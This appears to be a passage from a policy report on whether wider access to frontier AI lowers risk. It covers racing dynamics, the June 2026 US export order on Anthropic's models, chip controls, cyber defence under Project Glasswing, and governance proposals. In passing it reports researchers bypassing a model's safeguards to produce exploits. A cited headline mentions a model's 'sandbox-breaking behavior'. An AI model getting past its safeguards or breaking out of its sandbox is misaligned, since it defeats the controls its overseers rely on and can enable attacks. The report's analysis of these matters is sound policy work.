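Stafford and colleagues also find that a close race can be safer than an unequal one, which seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a small lead is dangerous because the runner-up can win for certain by being slightly less careful. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, winning depends on chance, and a laggard that catches up can match its old performance with a safer design. When enmity is high, the greatest danger can come from a laggard that can win only by taking a gamble.

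Helping a country catch up could therefore raise the risk at first and lower it later. A country that is hopelessly behind has no reason to gamble. With some help, it may get close enough to win and start taking chances. With much more help, it may draw level with the leader and become more careful again. A donor that stopped halfway would leave the country at the most dangerous point.

In this model, more enmity never reduces the risk. Stafford and colleagues think Britain would be unlikely to cut corners to catch up with a new American weapon, but that Russia might. This fits the earlier calculation about a friendly newcomer, and it means that an access policy should be judged partly by whether it turns friends into adversaries.

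### The American order of 12 June 2026

In June 2026 the United States briefly cut off even its closest allies from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two frontier models from the American company Anthropic. The episode gives some evidence of how countries react to exclusion. According to ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*, both use the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive security work.

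The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, two days after Fable's public release. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it required the company to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. An American official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

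The government was worried about misuse. ITPro reports that researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable's safeguards and used the model to look for software flaws and produce exploits. Anthropic replied that most of its models could find the same flaw, and that the test had not revealed any ability unique to Mythos. More than 100 security experts asked the government to lift the ban because it also deprived defenders of the models.

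The government eased the order in two stages. In late June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic could release Mythos to "certain trusted partners" (Fortune, 2026). South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026) puts the number at more than 100 companies and institutions, all described as American, so foreign users had to wait. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and access returned the next day, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

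In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks. It blocked most uses of the technique Amazon had found and offered the government more early access to models that could affect national security. Lutnick said the work would also "strengthen America's leadership in AI", which may not have reassured foreign customers. Even then, Anthropic was still trying to extend Mythos to more partners and could only say it hoped some would be abroad.

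US allies reacted to the export control within days. ASPI's *US export control on Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), a digest from an Australian security think tank, collects the responses up to 19 June.

| Who reacted | Reaction |
|---|---|
| Canada | Prime Minister Mark Carney warned against depending on a few advanced AI systems and compared the risk to the 2008 financial crisis |
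| United Kingdom | The government denied asking for an exemption and said it was in contact with Washington and Anthropic |
| European Commission | It began assessing the practical effects and said that measures should not discriminate against partners |
| European politicians | They renewed calls for European models, more computing power and support for the French developer Mistral |
| Australia | A newspaper article called for a stronger national position and fewer legal obstacles to training models in the country |
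| India | The debate about dependence on foreign AI revived |
| G7 leaders | They discussed giving "trusted partners" access to advanced American models |

These reactions are statements, debates and assessments, not new frontier projects, and nobody could have planned and funded a large training programme in one week. They show that a sudden cut-off alarms allies, but not that it makes them build frontier AI. Much better evidence of that would be a project that a government approved after 12 June, had not already planned, and kept funding once access returned.

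Some of these proposals would not create a new national competitor. Under the Australian article's proposal, foreign companies would train models in Australia, which could bring in investment without creating an Australian frontier developer. The G7 idea would secure access to American models, so a country that got it would have less need to build its own. The calls to support Mistral come closest to adding a competitor, but ASPI describes them as renewed, so European politicians had wanted this before the order.

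The order lasted only 18 days, but it may matter for much longer because it showed what Washington can do. ASPI analyst Gatra Priyandita concludes that other states will need stronger domestic capabilities, more varied partnerships and clearer arrangements with allies. Of these, only stronger domestic capabilities could add a competitor to the race, and they might consist of evaluators and data centres rather than a frontier model.

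In the same month, OpenAI also delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and limited it to a small group of vetted partners. Another cut-off could be easier to carry out. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises companies to consider whether they need controls to check users' nationality. With such checks in place, a government could exclude foreigners without cutting off its own citizens. That would make exclusion less disruptive at home and give foreign governments more reason to expect it.

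The order showed governments deciding whether to rely on foreign AI that hosted access can be withdrawn suddenly. In Stafford and Trager's model, the laggard refuses a payment when it expects the leader to stop paying later. An ally that saw a frontier model withdrawn overnight, and then restored to American organisations first, has a similar reason to doubt a promise of access.

### Chip controls and sovereign AI

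China has faced exclusion for longer. The United States tightened its restrictions on selling advanced chips to China in 2022, partly to stop the Chinese military from using them to develop new weapons. Stafford and colleagues note that the Chinese state was investing heavily in its own chip production. The controls alone don't explain this investment, because China had already created a national chip investment fund in 2014 and declared in 2017 that it intended to lead the world in AI by 2030.

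The controls may have increased an effort that was already under way. The chip fund raised about 139 billion yuan in its first round and 204 billion in its second, in 2019. In 2024 it raised 344 billion, about as much as the first two rounds together. But the fund had been growing before 2022, and the AI boom gave every large economy a reason to spend more on chips. Besides causing resentment, controls increase demand for Chinese chips, because Chinese companies can't buy the best American ones.

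Greater effort does not necessarily mean faster progress. Suppose, as an invented example, that controls halve the computing power a developer gets for each yuan, and its government responds by increasing spending by 40%. The developer then has 70% of the computing power it would have had without the controls, so they have slowed it down despite the extra spending. Spending would have to double to cancel the effect. The result would change if a domestic chip industry eventually caught up.

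China still has far less computing power than the United States, but by July 2026 two of its open-weight models were only months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks. Nearly four years of tighter controls on American chips had not removed China from the race. The controls may have kept it further behind, but nobody can observe how far it would have got with free access to those chips.

Chip controls involve the same trade-off as sharing, but in reverse, according to the formula in *Racing to the Precipice*. They can lengthen the leader's lead, which allows more safety, and increase enmity, which allows less. If the lead grows by 20% and enmity by 30%, the leader has to become about 8% less safe. If enmity grows by only 10%, the leader can be about 9% safer. The controls may have added relatively little to the enmity between China and the United States, which already had many other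 reasons for rivalry, whereas the same measure against Canada could add much more.

Governments outside the two leading states usually describe their plans as "sovereign AI", which can mean a data centre on their own soil, an open model adapted to their language, or a frontier developer. Only the last adds a competitor to the race to build frontier AI. A national data centre that runs on American chips also needs American approval to replace them, so it gives its owner less independence than the term "sovereign" suggests.

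Many of these plans are older than the June order. Canada promised 2 billion Canadian dollars for AI computing in its 2024 budget, and India approved a national AI programme that year with a budget of over 100 billion rupees (about $1.2 billion). Hosted access to the leading American models was widely available in both countries at the time. The French, Canadian and Emirati companies that GovAI listed in early 2025 were also pursuing frontier capabilities despite such access. These efforts are the clearest evidence that access to finished models isn't enough to stop others from building. Fear of losing access may still have been one motive, since governments could see the risk before June 2026.

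Even with guaranteed access to foreign AI, governments would have other reasons to build their own. A government that wants skilled jobs and taxable companies gets few of either by renting a foreign model. A defence ministry is unlikely to send its war plans through another country's servers. Some leaders want a national model for prestige, which a foreign one would not give them. Stafford and Trager's model includes a simple version of the economic motive, in which a state earns more from a discovery it alone has than from one it shares. Their bargain therefore fails when ordinary AI is very profitable, and the large sums that governments and companies now spend on AI suggest that they expect it to be.

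Security of supply is the motive for building frontier AI that sharing could most easily satisfy. A government that fears only a sudden cut-off might settle for a binding contract, several suppliers or an open-weight model kept in reserve. None of these requires a new frontier laboratory, and relying on an existing open-weight model adds almost nothing to what others can already do.

A government that wants an industry or an independent military capability would ask for more, probably its own large clusters or knowledge of how to train frontier models. These transfers are the most likely to keep it from starting from scratch, but they would also bring it closest to the frontier if it later decided to compete. A leader would be unwise to hand them over without a promise of restraint and a way to detect a breach.

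## Whether wider access makes the world harder to harm

A country that will never train a frontier model can still use AI to make a catastrophe less likely. Its programmers can look for software flaws before attackers find them, its health service may notice an unusual cluster of fevers sooner, and its hospitals can keep a local model in reserve in case a foreign supplier fails. How much this protects other countries depends on the danger, because one well-prepared country can sometimes protect all the others, but a single neglected one can sometimes undo their work.

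### How protection adds up

Economists distinguish three ways that separate efforts combine, following Hirshleifer's *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1983). Under the summation rule, a community's protection is the total of what its members contribute. Under the weakest-link rule it equals the smallest contribution, and under the best-shot rule it equals the largest. Suppose three countries put 2, 5 and 9 units of effort into protection. Their shared protection is 16 units under summation, 2 under weakest link and 9 under best shot. A donor that gives the first country two more units doubles everyone's protection under the weakest-link rule but adds nothing under the best-shot rule.

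Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, applies these rules to computer security and illustrates them with a walled city. Every builder's work counts if the defence depends on the wall's overall strength, but only the lowest point matters if attackers can enter there. If the city has several walls, only the highest matters. Varian shows that adding members makes a system more reliable under summation but less reliable under the weakest-link rule, because a larger group is more likely to include someone for whom protection takes a lot of effort.

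Most real tasks mix the rules, but one usually dominates.

| Task | Main rule | What wider access to AI could add |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing an outbreak before it leaves its country of origin | Weakest link | Most where disease surveillance is poorest |
| Designing a vaccine | Best shot | Little, if the best laboratories share their results |
| Finding software flaws | Summation | Something from each capable team, apart from duplicates |
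| Writing a repair | Best shot | Little, since one good repair serves every user |
| Installing the repair | Summation, up to a threshold | Most where people install repairs slowly or never |

Outbreak detection doesn't fit its rule perfectly. If one country's health service misses a disease, another country may detect it once it spreads there and warn everyone. But if each case leads to three more, a warning that comes four rounds of infection late leaves 81 times as many new cases to trace. AI could shorten the delay only where clinics record cases and laboratories can test samples.

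The rules also affect who is willing to pay. Hirshleifer showed that voluntary contributions fall furthest short of the ideal under the best-shot rule and come closest to it under the weakest-link rule. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) found the same pattern. When everything depends on the weakest member, nobody can leave the job to others. But a government with two security engineers may be unable to afford more, in which case richer countries that share the danger have a selfish reason to pay for them.

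### Why protecting half the world is not enough

Some harms spread by themselves, such as a contagious disease or a computer worm (a program that copies itself from machine to machine). Suppose each infected system infects three others when nobody has any protection. If a share *v* of systems has complete protection and the infection strikes at random, each infected system infects only 3(1 − *v*) others. The outbreak shrinks once that number is below one:

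*3(1 − v) < 1, so v > 1 − 1/3, or about 67%*

| Share protected | New infections from each case | New cases in the tenth round, starting from one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 59,049 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 58 |
| 60% | 1.2 | 6 |
| 80% | 0.6 | Almost certainly none |

Protecting half the systems slows the outbreak a great deal but doesn't stop it. By the twentieth round there would be over 3,000 new cases. The protected half is still at risk, because vaccines and software repairs sometimes fail, and because protected people still rely on ports, hospitals and payment systems that others run. If protection works only 90% of the time, stopping the outbreak requires protecting 74% of systems.

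The threshold also rises with the number of systems each infected system infects. If that number is ten, 90% of systems need protection. A worm that infects a hundred others would require 99%, which probably no repair has ever reached quickly. A high world average can also leave some countries exposed. If most contacts are within countries, an outbreak can grow at full speed in a country with no protection even when 80% of the world has it.

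This reasoning does not apply to every attack. If an intruder wants to shut down a particular power company, fixing other companies' software does not protect it.

### The case for resilience

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner agrees that advanced AI could make terrible attacks easier and that some people would attempt them. Her objection to restriction is that the cost of reaching any fixed capability keeps falling. A government can track the few largest computing clusters, but a terrorist needs only a model that is good enough. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium, until inspectors had to watch anyone with a large plot of land because soil contains traces of uranium.

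Toner would therefore use the adaptation buffer to build defences. Governments could lengthen the buffer by modestly delaying the release of dangerous capabilities, or by forecasting them earlier. While it lasts, they could train the operators of critical infrastructure, build the best models into widely used security software, and plan how to recover from a large attack. Her suggestions for defending against disease include stockpiles of protective equipment, better monitoring, and medicines that work against many pathogens. She says she isn't an expert in either field and offers these ideas as a sketch. She also doubts the plan would work if several new threats arrived within a few years, or if someone found a way to make models that are already public much better at hacking.

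Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, go further in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They argue that a model often can't distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, since a persuasive email may be marketing or fraud. They would put the main defences at the points attackers must get past, such as email filters, browsers and checks on buyers of dangerous biological materials. They also want powerful AI to be widely available so that defenders can find and fix weaknesses in their own systems before attackers exploit them. They accept that some of their proposals, including open model releases, could make a superintelligent system harder to control if anyone built one.

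Kapoor and Narayanan also expect AI to spread slowly through the economy, which would give institutions time to adjust. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, disputes this in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The disagreement matters less for misuse. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan point out that an attacker can skip the slow process by which organisations adopt AI, so a tool that reaches everyone on the same day may help attackers first.

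Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, give the most systematic account of what defences might consist of. They divide the path to harm into five steps. Someone develops a capability, it spreads, somebody uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm has wider effects. Restriction acts on the first two steps and adaptation on the last three. Against a terrorist attack on a power grid, for example:

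- **Avoidance** makes the attack harder or less attractive, for instance through agreements between countries to track down and prosecute attackers.
- **Defence** makes the attack less likely to succeed, for instance by using AI to find and mend flaws.
- **Remedy** limits the damage, for instance with backup power for hospitals and drills for restarting the grid.

Bernardi and colleagues define adaptation as reducing harm from AI without changing which capabilities exist or how far they have spread. On that definition, building resilience and spreading AI are separate policies. A government can buy backup generators without receiving any AI, and even a great deal of AI may not make it more resilient. Bernardi and colleagues call a society resilient if it can keep identifying risks, choosing responses and checking that those responses work. This takes money, technical staff and functioning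 institutions. The case for resilience is therefore a strong argument for paying for defences in poorer countries, but a weaker one for giving them more capable models.

### What happens when both sides improve

Wider access helps attackers as well as defenders, so it reduces risk only if defenders gain more. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, ask what happens when both sides invest more. In their models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks through undiscovered flaws, growing investment favours the attacker at first and the defender later. A wall along half a border does little good because an invader can go round it, but doubling its length closes the gap. The Maginot Line, France's chain of fortifications, did not cover the Belgian border, and Germany exploited this when it invaded in the Second World War. Garfinkel and Dafoe find it plausible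 that France would have done notably better if both sides had spent twice as much.

A simple calculation, which is not their model, gives the same pattern for software. Suppose a program has ten flaws, and attackers and defenders each have a chance *p* of finding any one of them, independently of each other. Defenders mend a share *f* of what they find before anyone attacks. The average number of flaws that attackers can use is then:

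*Usable flaws = 10 × p × (1 − f × p)*

| Chance that each side finds a flaw | Usable flaws if defenders mend all they find | Usable flaws if they mend a fifth |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 10% | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| 90% | 0.9 | 7.4 |
| 99% | 0.1 | 7.9 |

In this model, better tools eventually favour defence only if defenders find flaws and fix more than half of them in time. If defenders fix every flaw they find, better tools make the program less safe at first and then much safer. If they fix only a fifth, better tools keep helping attackers. A country that receives an excellent flaw-finding AI model but has nobody to make repairs stays in the right-hand column.

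These figures also assume that attackers and defenders find flaws independently. If both use the same model, they will tend to find the same flaws, so a defender who searches first and fixes everything they find leaves fewer for the attacker. Giving defenders a model a few months early could therefore help more than estimated, as long as they use the time to make repairs.

### Where defence lags

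The prospects for defence are worse in biology. A software company can send one repair to millions of machines overnight, but a vaccine has to be designed, tested, manufactured, shipped and injected into one person after another, and AI mainly speeds up the design. Suppose a disease starts with one case and each infected person infects three others after five days. If nothing slowed the spread, the twentieth round of infection, on day 100, would alone produce about 3.5 billion cases. In reality, people would stay at home and the disease would run out of people to infect. Even so, a vaccine that arrived after 100 days, which would be very fast, would come too late to be the main defence.

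The early defences would have to be in place before anyone knows what the pathogen is, such as masks, clean air, disease monitoring and checks on who can buy dangerous materials. Many of these need no AI. Kapoor and Narayanan emphasise the checks, since an attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. The trial in which novices struggled with laboratory work, with or without AI, supports their argument. But checks on DNA orders follow the weakest-link rule, because an attacker can look for a supplier that doesn't screen its customers. A law requiring the last few suppliers to screen would do more than a better screening tool for firms that already screen.

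In biology, the argument for wide access is strongest for disease surveillance and weakest for models that could help someone design or make a pathogen. Giving a weak health service a good surveillance tool also protects neighbouring countries. Giving another hundred countries an advanced biological model may produce some useful medicines, but countries could share most of those medicines without sharing the model. In 2025, Toner thought AI's ability to help novices make known pathogens was already predictable enough for governments to start preparing. They needed to start that early because factories and stockpiles take years to build.

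### Project Glasswing

Project Glasswing shows how defenders can use a powerful model that attackers don't yet have. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too risky for unrestricted release, to about 50 organisations so they could search their own software for flaws. Most were American, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, according to Business Standard's *India gets access to Anthropic's powerful AI cyber security model Mythos*. Banks, regulators and governments elsewhere soon asked for access, or at least for briefings on what the model had found.

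The second group came on 2 June. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more organisations, based in more than 15 countries and including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people. It would not say which countries they were in, as IDM's *Anthropic Expands AI Cyber Defence Program to ANZ* reports, but the Financial Times named fourteen from its own sources:

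| Region | Countries named |
|---|---|
| Europe | Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain, Sweden, Switzerland |
| Asia | India, Japan, South Korea |
| North America | Canada |
| Oceania | Australia, New Zealand |

None of the fourteen named countries is in Africa, Latin America, the Middle East or South-East Asia, and India is the only one that isn't rich. The list is incomplete, so one or two of the unnamed countries may be in those regions. Some new members also work across borders, including NATO and SWIFT, the network banks use for international payments.

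Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, and warned that these companies could release them without safeguards. Counting from June, that is between December 2026 and June 2027. Defenders who got the model in April would have a head start of 8 to 14 months, and those who joined in June would have at least two months less. Countries outside the programme could not use the model themselves during that time. The estimate is Anthropic's own forecast, but the UK AI Security Institute found that open-weight models lag by 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks, which suggests that the forecast is, if anything, too long.

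The partners found flaws much faster than anyone mended them. The published figures cover different things, and adding them together would be a mistake.

| Published in 2026 | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| June | More than 10,000 | High- or critical-severity flaws that the first partners had found |
| October | At least 129,000 | Verified flaws that partners found from April to July |
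| October | 5,500 | Flaws that Anthropic found in open-source software from April to October |
| October | More than 9,300 | Repairs released |
| November | 37,966 | Findings on Anthropic's public ledger, of which 217 bore the mark "fixed" |

CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that more than 33,000 of the flaws in the October count were of high or critical severity, and that Anthropic believes the true total is at least five times higher. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* notes that the figures come from only 33 organisations. The repairs it reports work out at about seven for every hundred flaws. One repair can fix several flaws, and many flaws are minor, but this is still far below the half that defenders needed in the calculation above.

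The November figures come from *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck. Its researcher Patrick Garrity found that Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings to the ledger since September but recorded only 15 more fixes. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports. False alarms take time that maintainers could have spent on repairs. The ledger could be missing some fixes, but the true number would have to be almost ninety times the recorded number for half of the findings to be fixed.

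Anthropic said in June that the bottleneck had become verifying, disclosing and patching flaws, and that it would shift its support towards those tasks. Many partners were already using the model to write fixes. This could speed up the work, but someone still has to check that a fix doesn't break a system people depend on.

Firefox offers some evidence on how close defenders are to running out of flaws to find. Its maker, Mozilla, has used successive Claude models on it all year. Mozilla engineer Brian Grinstead says each round left fewer and subtler bugs, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Yet Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November, roughly doubled the previous version's results. The tools may be improving faster than the flaws are getting scarcer, so an attacker with next year's model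 will probably still find flaws in a program that defenders searched with this year's.

In October Anthropic merged Glasswing into a larger programme. Smaller security firms, operators of critical infrastructure and open-source maintainers can now apply for its first level, and the company aims to answer within days, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026). Anthropic and the US government jointly review applicants for the highest level, which covers tests of systems such as power grids and government networks. A ministry in a country on bad terms with Washington may therefore struggle to get access to the best model for testing the systems whose failure would do the most harm.

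### What countries outside the programme gain

A country can benefit from Glasswing without being in it or paying for it. Firefox is the same program in Malawi as in Canada, so when Mozilla fixes a flaw, users in both countries get the fix. Anthropic chose many of its new partners because organisations around the world rely on their software. For such products, each searcher's efforts add to the total number of flaws found (summation), while one good repair is enough for everyone (best shot).

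Glasswing doesn't protect software that none of its participants examine. A national identity register or hospital records system written by a local contractor may be used nowhere else, and its flaws will remain until someone searches it with a capable model. Kapoor and Narayanan similarly call Glasswing important but insufficient, because they expect schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies to remain poorly defended, even in rich countries.

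Users also have to install the repairs. A phone or browser with a good connection often updates itself, but an old phone may no longer receive updates, and a clinic with an expensive or unreliable connection may postpone them. Power and water companies may postpone them for years. Anthropic's figure of 9,300 is for repairs that companies have released, whether or not users have installed them.

A patch can even make things worse for people who don't install it, because it shows attackers where the flaw was. The program Google found, exploit_agent, already attacks this way. If Glasswing leads to thousands of extra patches, people who are slow to install them may face more attacks than before, while those who install them quickly become safer.

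This matters to everyone if the attack spreads by itself. Suppose half the world's computers are in richer countries, where 95% have the repair installed, and half are in poorer countries, where 30% do. The average is 62.5%, below the 67% needed to stop the worm that infects three other machines. Installing the repair on every computer in the richer half would raise the average to only 65%. Raising the poorer half from 30% to 40% would bring the average to 67.5%, and the worm would die out. These numbers are invented, but they show how helping the least protected can do more for a rich country than further spending at home.

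Useful help in this example could mean paying technicians, replacing machines that no longer receive updates, or setting up incident response teams in the many low-income countries that have none. An AI assistant might help an inexperienced technician do the work, but a frontier model would rarely be necessary because someone else has already found the flaw and written the fix.

### Many users of the same few models

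Wider use of AI also makes more services depend on it. If a hospital uses a model to sort urgent cases and the supplier fails, or withdraws the model as Anthropic did after the American order of June 2026, the hospital needs another model or staff who can still do the job.

A second supplier helps only if it doesn't fail at the same time as the first. Suppose each of two suppliers is down 1% of the time. If their failures are independent, both are down 0.01% of the time. If a tenth of the failures have a shared cause, such as a fault at a cloud company both use, both are down about 0.11% of the time, eleven times as often. If both suppliers resell the same model, a flaw in it takes out both.

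Security specialists call this kind of dependence a monoculture, after fields planted with a single crop. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the worms of the 2000s, which spread widely because so many computers ran Microsoft Windows. They use the example to argue against restricting who may build models, since that leaves the world with fewer of them. This is a good argument for having more suppliers, but it doesn't show that more users would help, because a hundred new countries subscribing to the same model would add to the monoculture.

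Much of today's diffusion may consist of many countries using the same company's models. Anthropic and a partner plan to take medical AI to some 100 countries, including Sudan, Haiti and Mongolia, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Is Taking Medical AI Global With a New Partnership* (2026). This may help doctors there give better care, and could help them spot outbreaks sooner. But if they all rely on one company's models, the same mistake about a rare disease could appear in many countries at once.

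The number of users matters little compared with how they are spread across models. Suppose 100 countries use AI in their hospitals, with 80 relying on one model, 10 on a second and 10 on a third. The chance that two countries picked at random share a model is about 66%. If 50 more countries join in the same proportions, the chance stays at 66%, but a flaw in the leading model now affects 120 countries instead of 80. If the 50 all choose a fourth model, the chance falls to 40%, and a flaw in the leading model still affects only 80.

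Open weights don't automatically prevent shared weaknesses. Ten thousand copies of one downloaded model have the same flaws, and a version that a university adapts to its own language probably inherits most of them. The provider of a hosted model can fix a flaw for every customer at once, whereas owners of downloaded copies each have to install a new version, and some never will.

A more diverse set of models also means more systems to test, and a country with few evaluators might be safer with one good model than with three that nobody has checked. New frontier developers would also add to the race and increase the number of people who could release something dangerous. But a model behind the frontier can still serve as a backup. A hospital that normally uses a hosted model could keep an older open-weight model from a different developer on its own machines. The older model would do the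 work less well, but it would keep running if the main supplier cut off access.

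## Whether wider access wins support for global rules and checks concentrated power

A backup model can keep a hospital running after a foreign supplier cuts off access, but it gives the country no say in what that supplier builds next. Many governments want both the technology and a say in its development. Some supporters of wider access think granting both would make a catastrophe less likely, because governments that gain from AI and help write its rules would support limits on its most dangerous uses. They also hope wider access would stop a few people from gaining overwhelming power.

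### From sharing to compliance

The argument that wider access wins support for global rules has three steps. A state that shares in AI's benefits and in decisions about it is more willing to accept limits. A state that has accepted limits is more likely to obey them, report accidents and admit inspectors. As more states do so, developers have fewer places to do forbidden work.

Any of the steps can fail. A government may welcome free technology and still turn inspectors away, or it may sign an agreement and have no staff to carry it out. Whether the last step succeeds depends on the kind of work being regulated. Suppose a rule spreads from 100 of 190 countries to 180, cutting the number of havens without it from 90 to 10. Publishing a model with its safeguards removed takes only a server in one of the remaining ten, while training a frontier model takes a huge data centre, which perhaps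 none of the original 90 ever had.

A country without a frontier laboratory gives up very little by promising not to build dangerous models. It can, however, report incidents, search its ports for smuggled chips, prosecute people who run AI on stolen accounts, and help a foreign hospital trace an attack. Wide participation is valuable for this work, although most low-income countries would first need to set up incident response teams.

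A country can benefit from AI without having a say in decisions about it, or the reverse. A health ministry may use an American model in every clinic and have no influence over how the company tests it. The same country has a vote at the United Nations, but the Russian analyst Anna Sytnik points out that the UN offers 193 states a forum and does not itself distribute chips, cloud computing or rights to models (Sytnik, in *Интеллектуальное большинство*). Benefits give a state something to lose if it breaks the rules. Having a vote may lead a state to see the rules as fair, but the state can also use that vote to weaken them.

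Danish (2026) sets out developing countries' priorities in *Engaging the UN Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence for the Global South*, a paper for the South Centre, a research organisation that those countries run together. He wants the UN's scientific panel to study access to frontier models, technology transfer, and who captures the value of poor countries' data. He also wants money to help these countries take part in the many forums on AI, where he thinks others often push their concerns aside. He mentions guardrails against harm but doesn't call for limits on frontier development. A state that gets what he asks for might support such limits out of goodwill, but a donor that wants that support would be wiser to make it a condition of the help.

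### Chips for Peace

In *Chips for Peace*, O'Keefe (2024) proposes a deal of this kind. The United States and its democratic allies would lead a group of states that share AI's benefits, regulate their own frontier developers and keep dangerous capabilities from outsiders. Most states willing to follow the rules could join.

| Commitment | What the leading states must do | What the other members must do |
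|---|---|---|
| Safety | Test frontier models for dangerous abilities, restrict those that have them, and monitor the companies that use the most computing power | Apply the same standards to frontier models that anyone builds or uses on their territory |
| Benefits | Provide subsidised models, help with adapting them, computing power to run them, training or cash | Say which of these they want, and help to design the deal from the start |
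| Non-proliferation | Protect model weights from theft and coordinate export controls | Help to keep chips and high-risk models from non-members |

The rules would cover only models that could contribute to large-scale harm, so a crop-advice app would fall under national law. A central organisation would write the standards, and each state would put them into its own law. Inspectors and other members would check compliance. A state that broke the rules would risk expulsion, which would cut it off from frontier hardware and software.

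Whether that threat works can be put as a simple condition, which is not O'Keefe's. Let *G* be what a state gains by breaking the rules, *q* the chance that others catch it, and *B* the value of the future benefits it would then lose. The state does better by complying if:

*q × B > G*

If cheating is worth $20 million and the chance of being caught is 25%, the benefits a cheater would lose if caught must be worth more than $80 million to deter it. Better inspection can substitute for larger benefits, since a 50% chance of detection would lower that threshold to $40 million.

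*B* includes only what the leaders can take back, such as hosted access, rented computing and yearly payments. It excludes downloaded weights and trained engineers. O'Keefe warns that a badly designed agreement would defeat its own purpose by letting a state leave with its chips and model weights.

Members must also believe that the leaders won't cut them off if they behave well. If a member thinks there is a 50% chance that it will lose access however well it behaves, good behaviour does only half as much to protect its access, and the benefits in the example would have to be worth $160 million. The American order of June 2026 made this worry more reasonable by cutting off even close allies from two frontier models.

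It is harder to see who would punish the United States for breaking the rules. Its allies would have some leverage, because the Dutch company ASML and Taiwan's TSMC are essential to the supply of advanced chips. O'Keefe also suggests procedures to restrain powerful members from acting alone. But he expects the most influential states to do much of the enforcement, and they are unlikely to enforce the rules against their own military projects. He thinks the plan works best if private companies do most frontier development, since states may regulate companies more willingly than themselves.

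The plan's greatest weakness is that China could offer countries an alternative. O'Keefe wrote that if China built an independent chip industry, the agreement would be seriously weaker unless China joined. He also expected China to offer aid with fewer conditions. Two years later, Chinese developers were publishing open-weight models only months behind the best closed ones on cyber tasks, so a state that disliked the inspectors could already use those models instead.

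### Lessons from the ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the best-known treaty that paid poorer countries to accept limits on a dangerous technology. It restricted CFCs, ozone-destroying chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. Developing countries that used little of them got ten extra years to comply. In 1990 the members agreed to create a fund to pay these countries' extra costs of switching to substitutes. China and India, which had held out for such help, joined in 1991 and 1992. Every UN member eventually ratified the treaty.

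This fits the first step of the argument well, but countries had another reason to join besides the fund. The treaty restricted trade in CFCs with countries outside it, so a country that refused to join could lose its suppliers and customers. Because the fund and the trade restrictions operated at the same time, it is impossible to tell from the number of members how much each contributed.

Joining the treaty was also easier than complying with it. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising for several years, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The fund had paid China to stop making CFCs, but the payments did not prevent cheating. Emissions fell again after the discovery became public, and detection probably helped to end the cheating.

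Violations of an AI agreement would be much harder to detect. CFC-11 drifts around the world, so a few stations can measure it without any government's permission. Outsiders can spot a large data centre by its buildings and electricity use, but they can't tell from these whether it is training a dangerous model or forecasting the weather. An AI agreement would therefore depend more on inspectors and honest reports.

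The ozone fund also paid factories to replace a harmful product with a safer one, whereas AI aid often supplies a version of the technology that the rules are meant to limit. A closer equivalent would be paying a country to give up a frontier project, but few countries that receive aid have one.

### What governments agreed to in 2026

Interest in AI diplomacy grew quickly. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, told Goldberg that 135 countries mentioned AI in their speeches to the General Assembly in September 2026, up from close to 50 the year before and three in 2017. Mentioning AI in a speech doesn't commit a government to anything, and a government may raise AI because it wants more of it.

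Supporters of global governance can most easily cite the vote of 12 February, when the General Assembly backed the UN's scientific panel by 117 to 2. Two states abstained, and the other 72 UN members did not take part. According to Danish, the vote approved the panel's forty members. A yes vote did not commit a government to any limit on AI.

The panel itself can't propose an international body to analyse models before their release. At a United Nations briefing on 1 July, a reporter asked why it had not recommended one. Its co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, replied that making recommendations was not their job. Bengio thought policy advice would politicise the panel's work and damage its ability to provide evidence.

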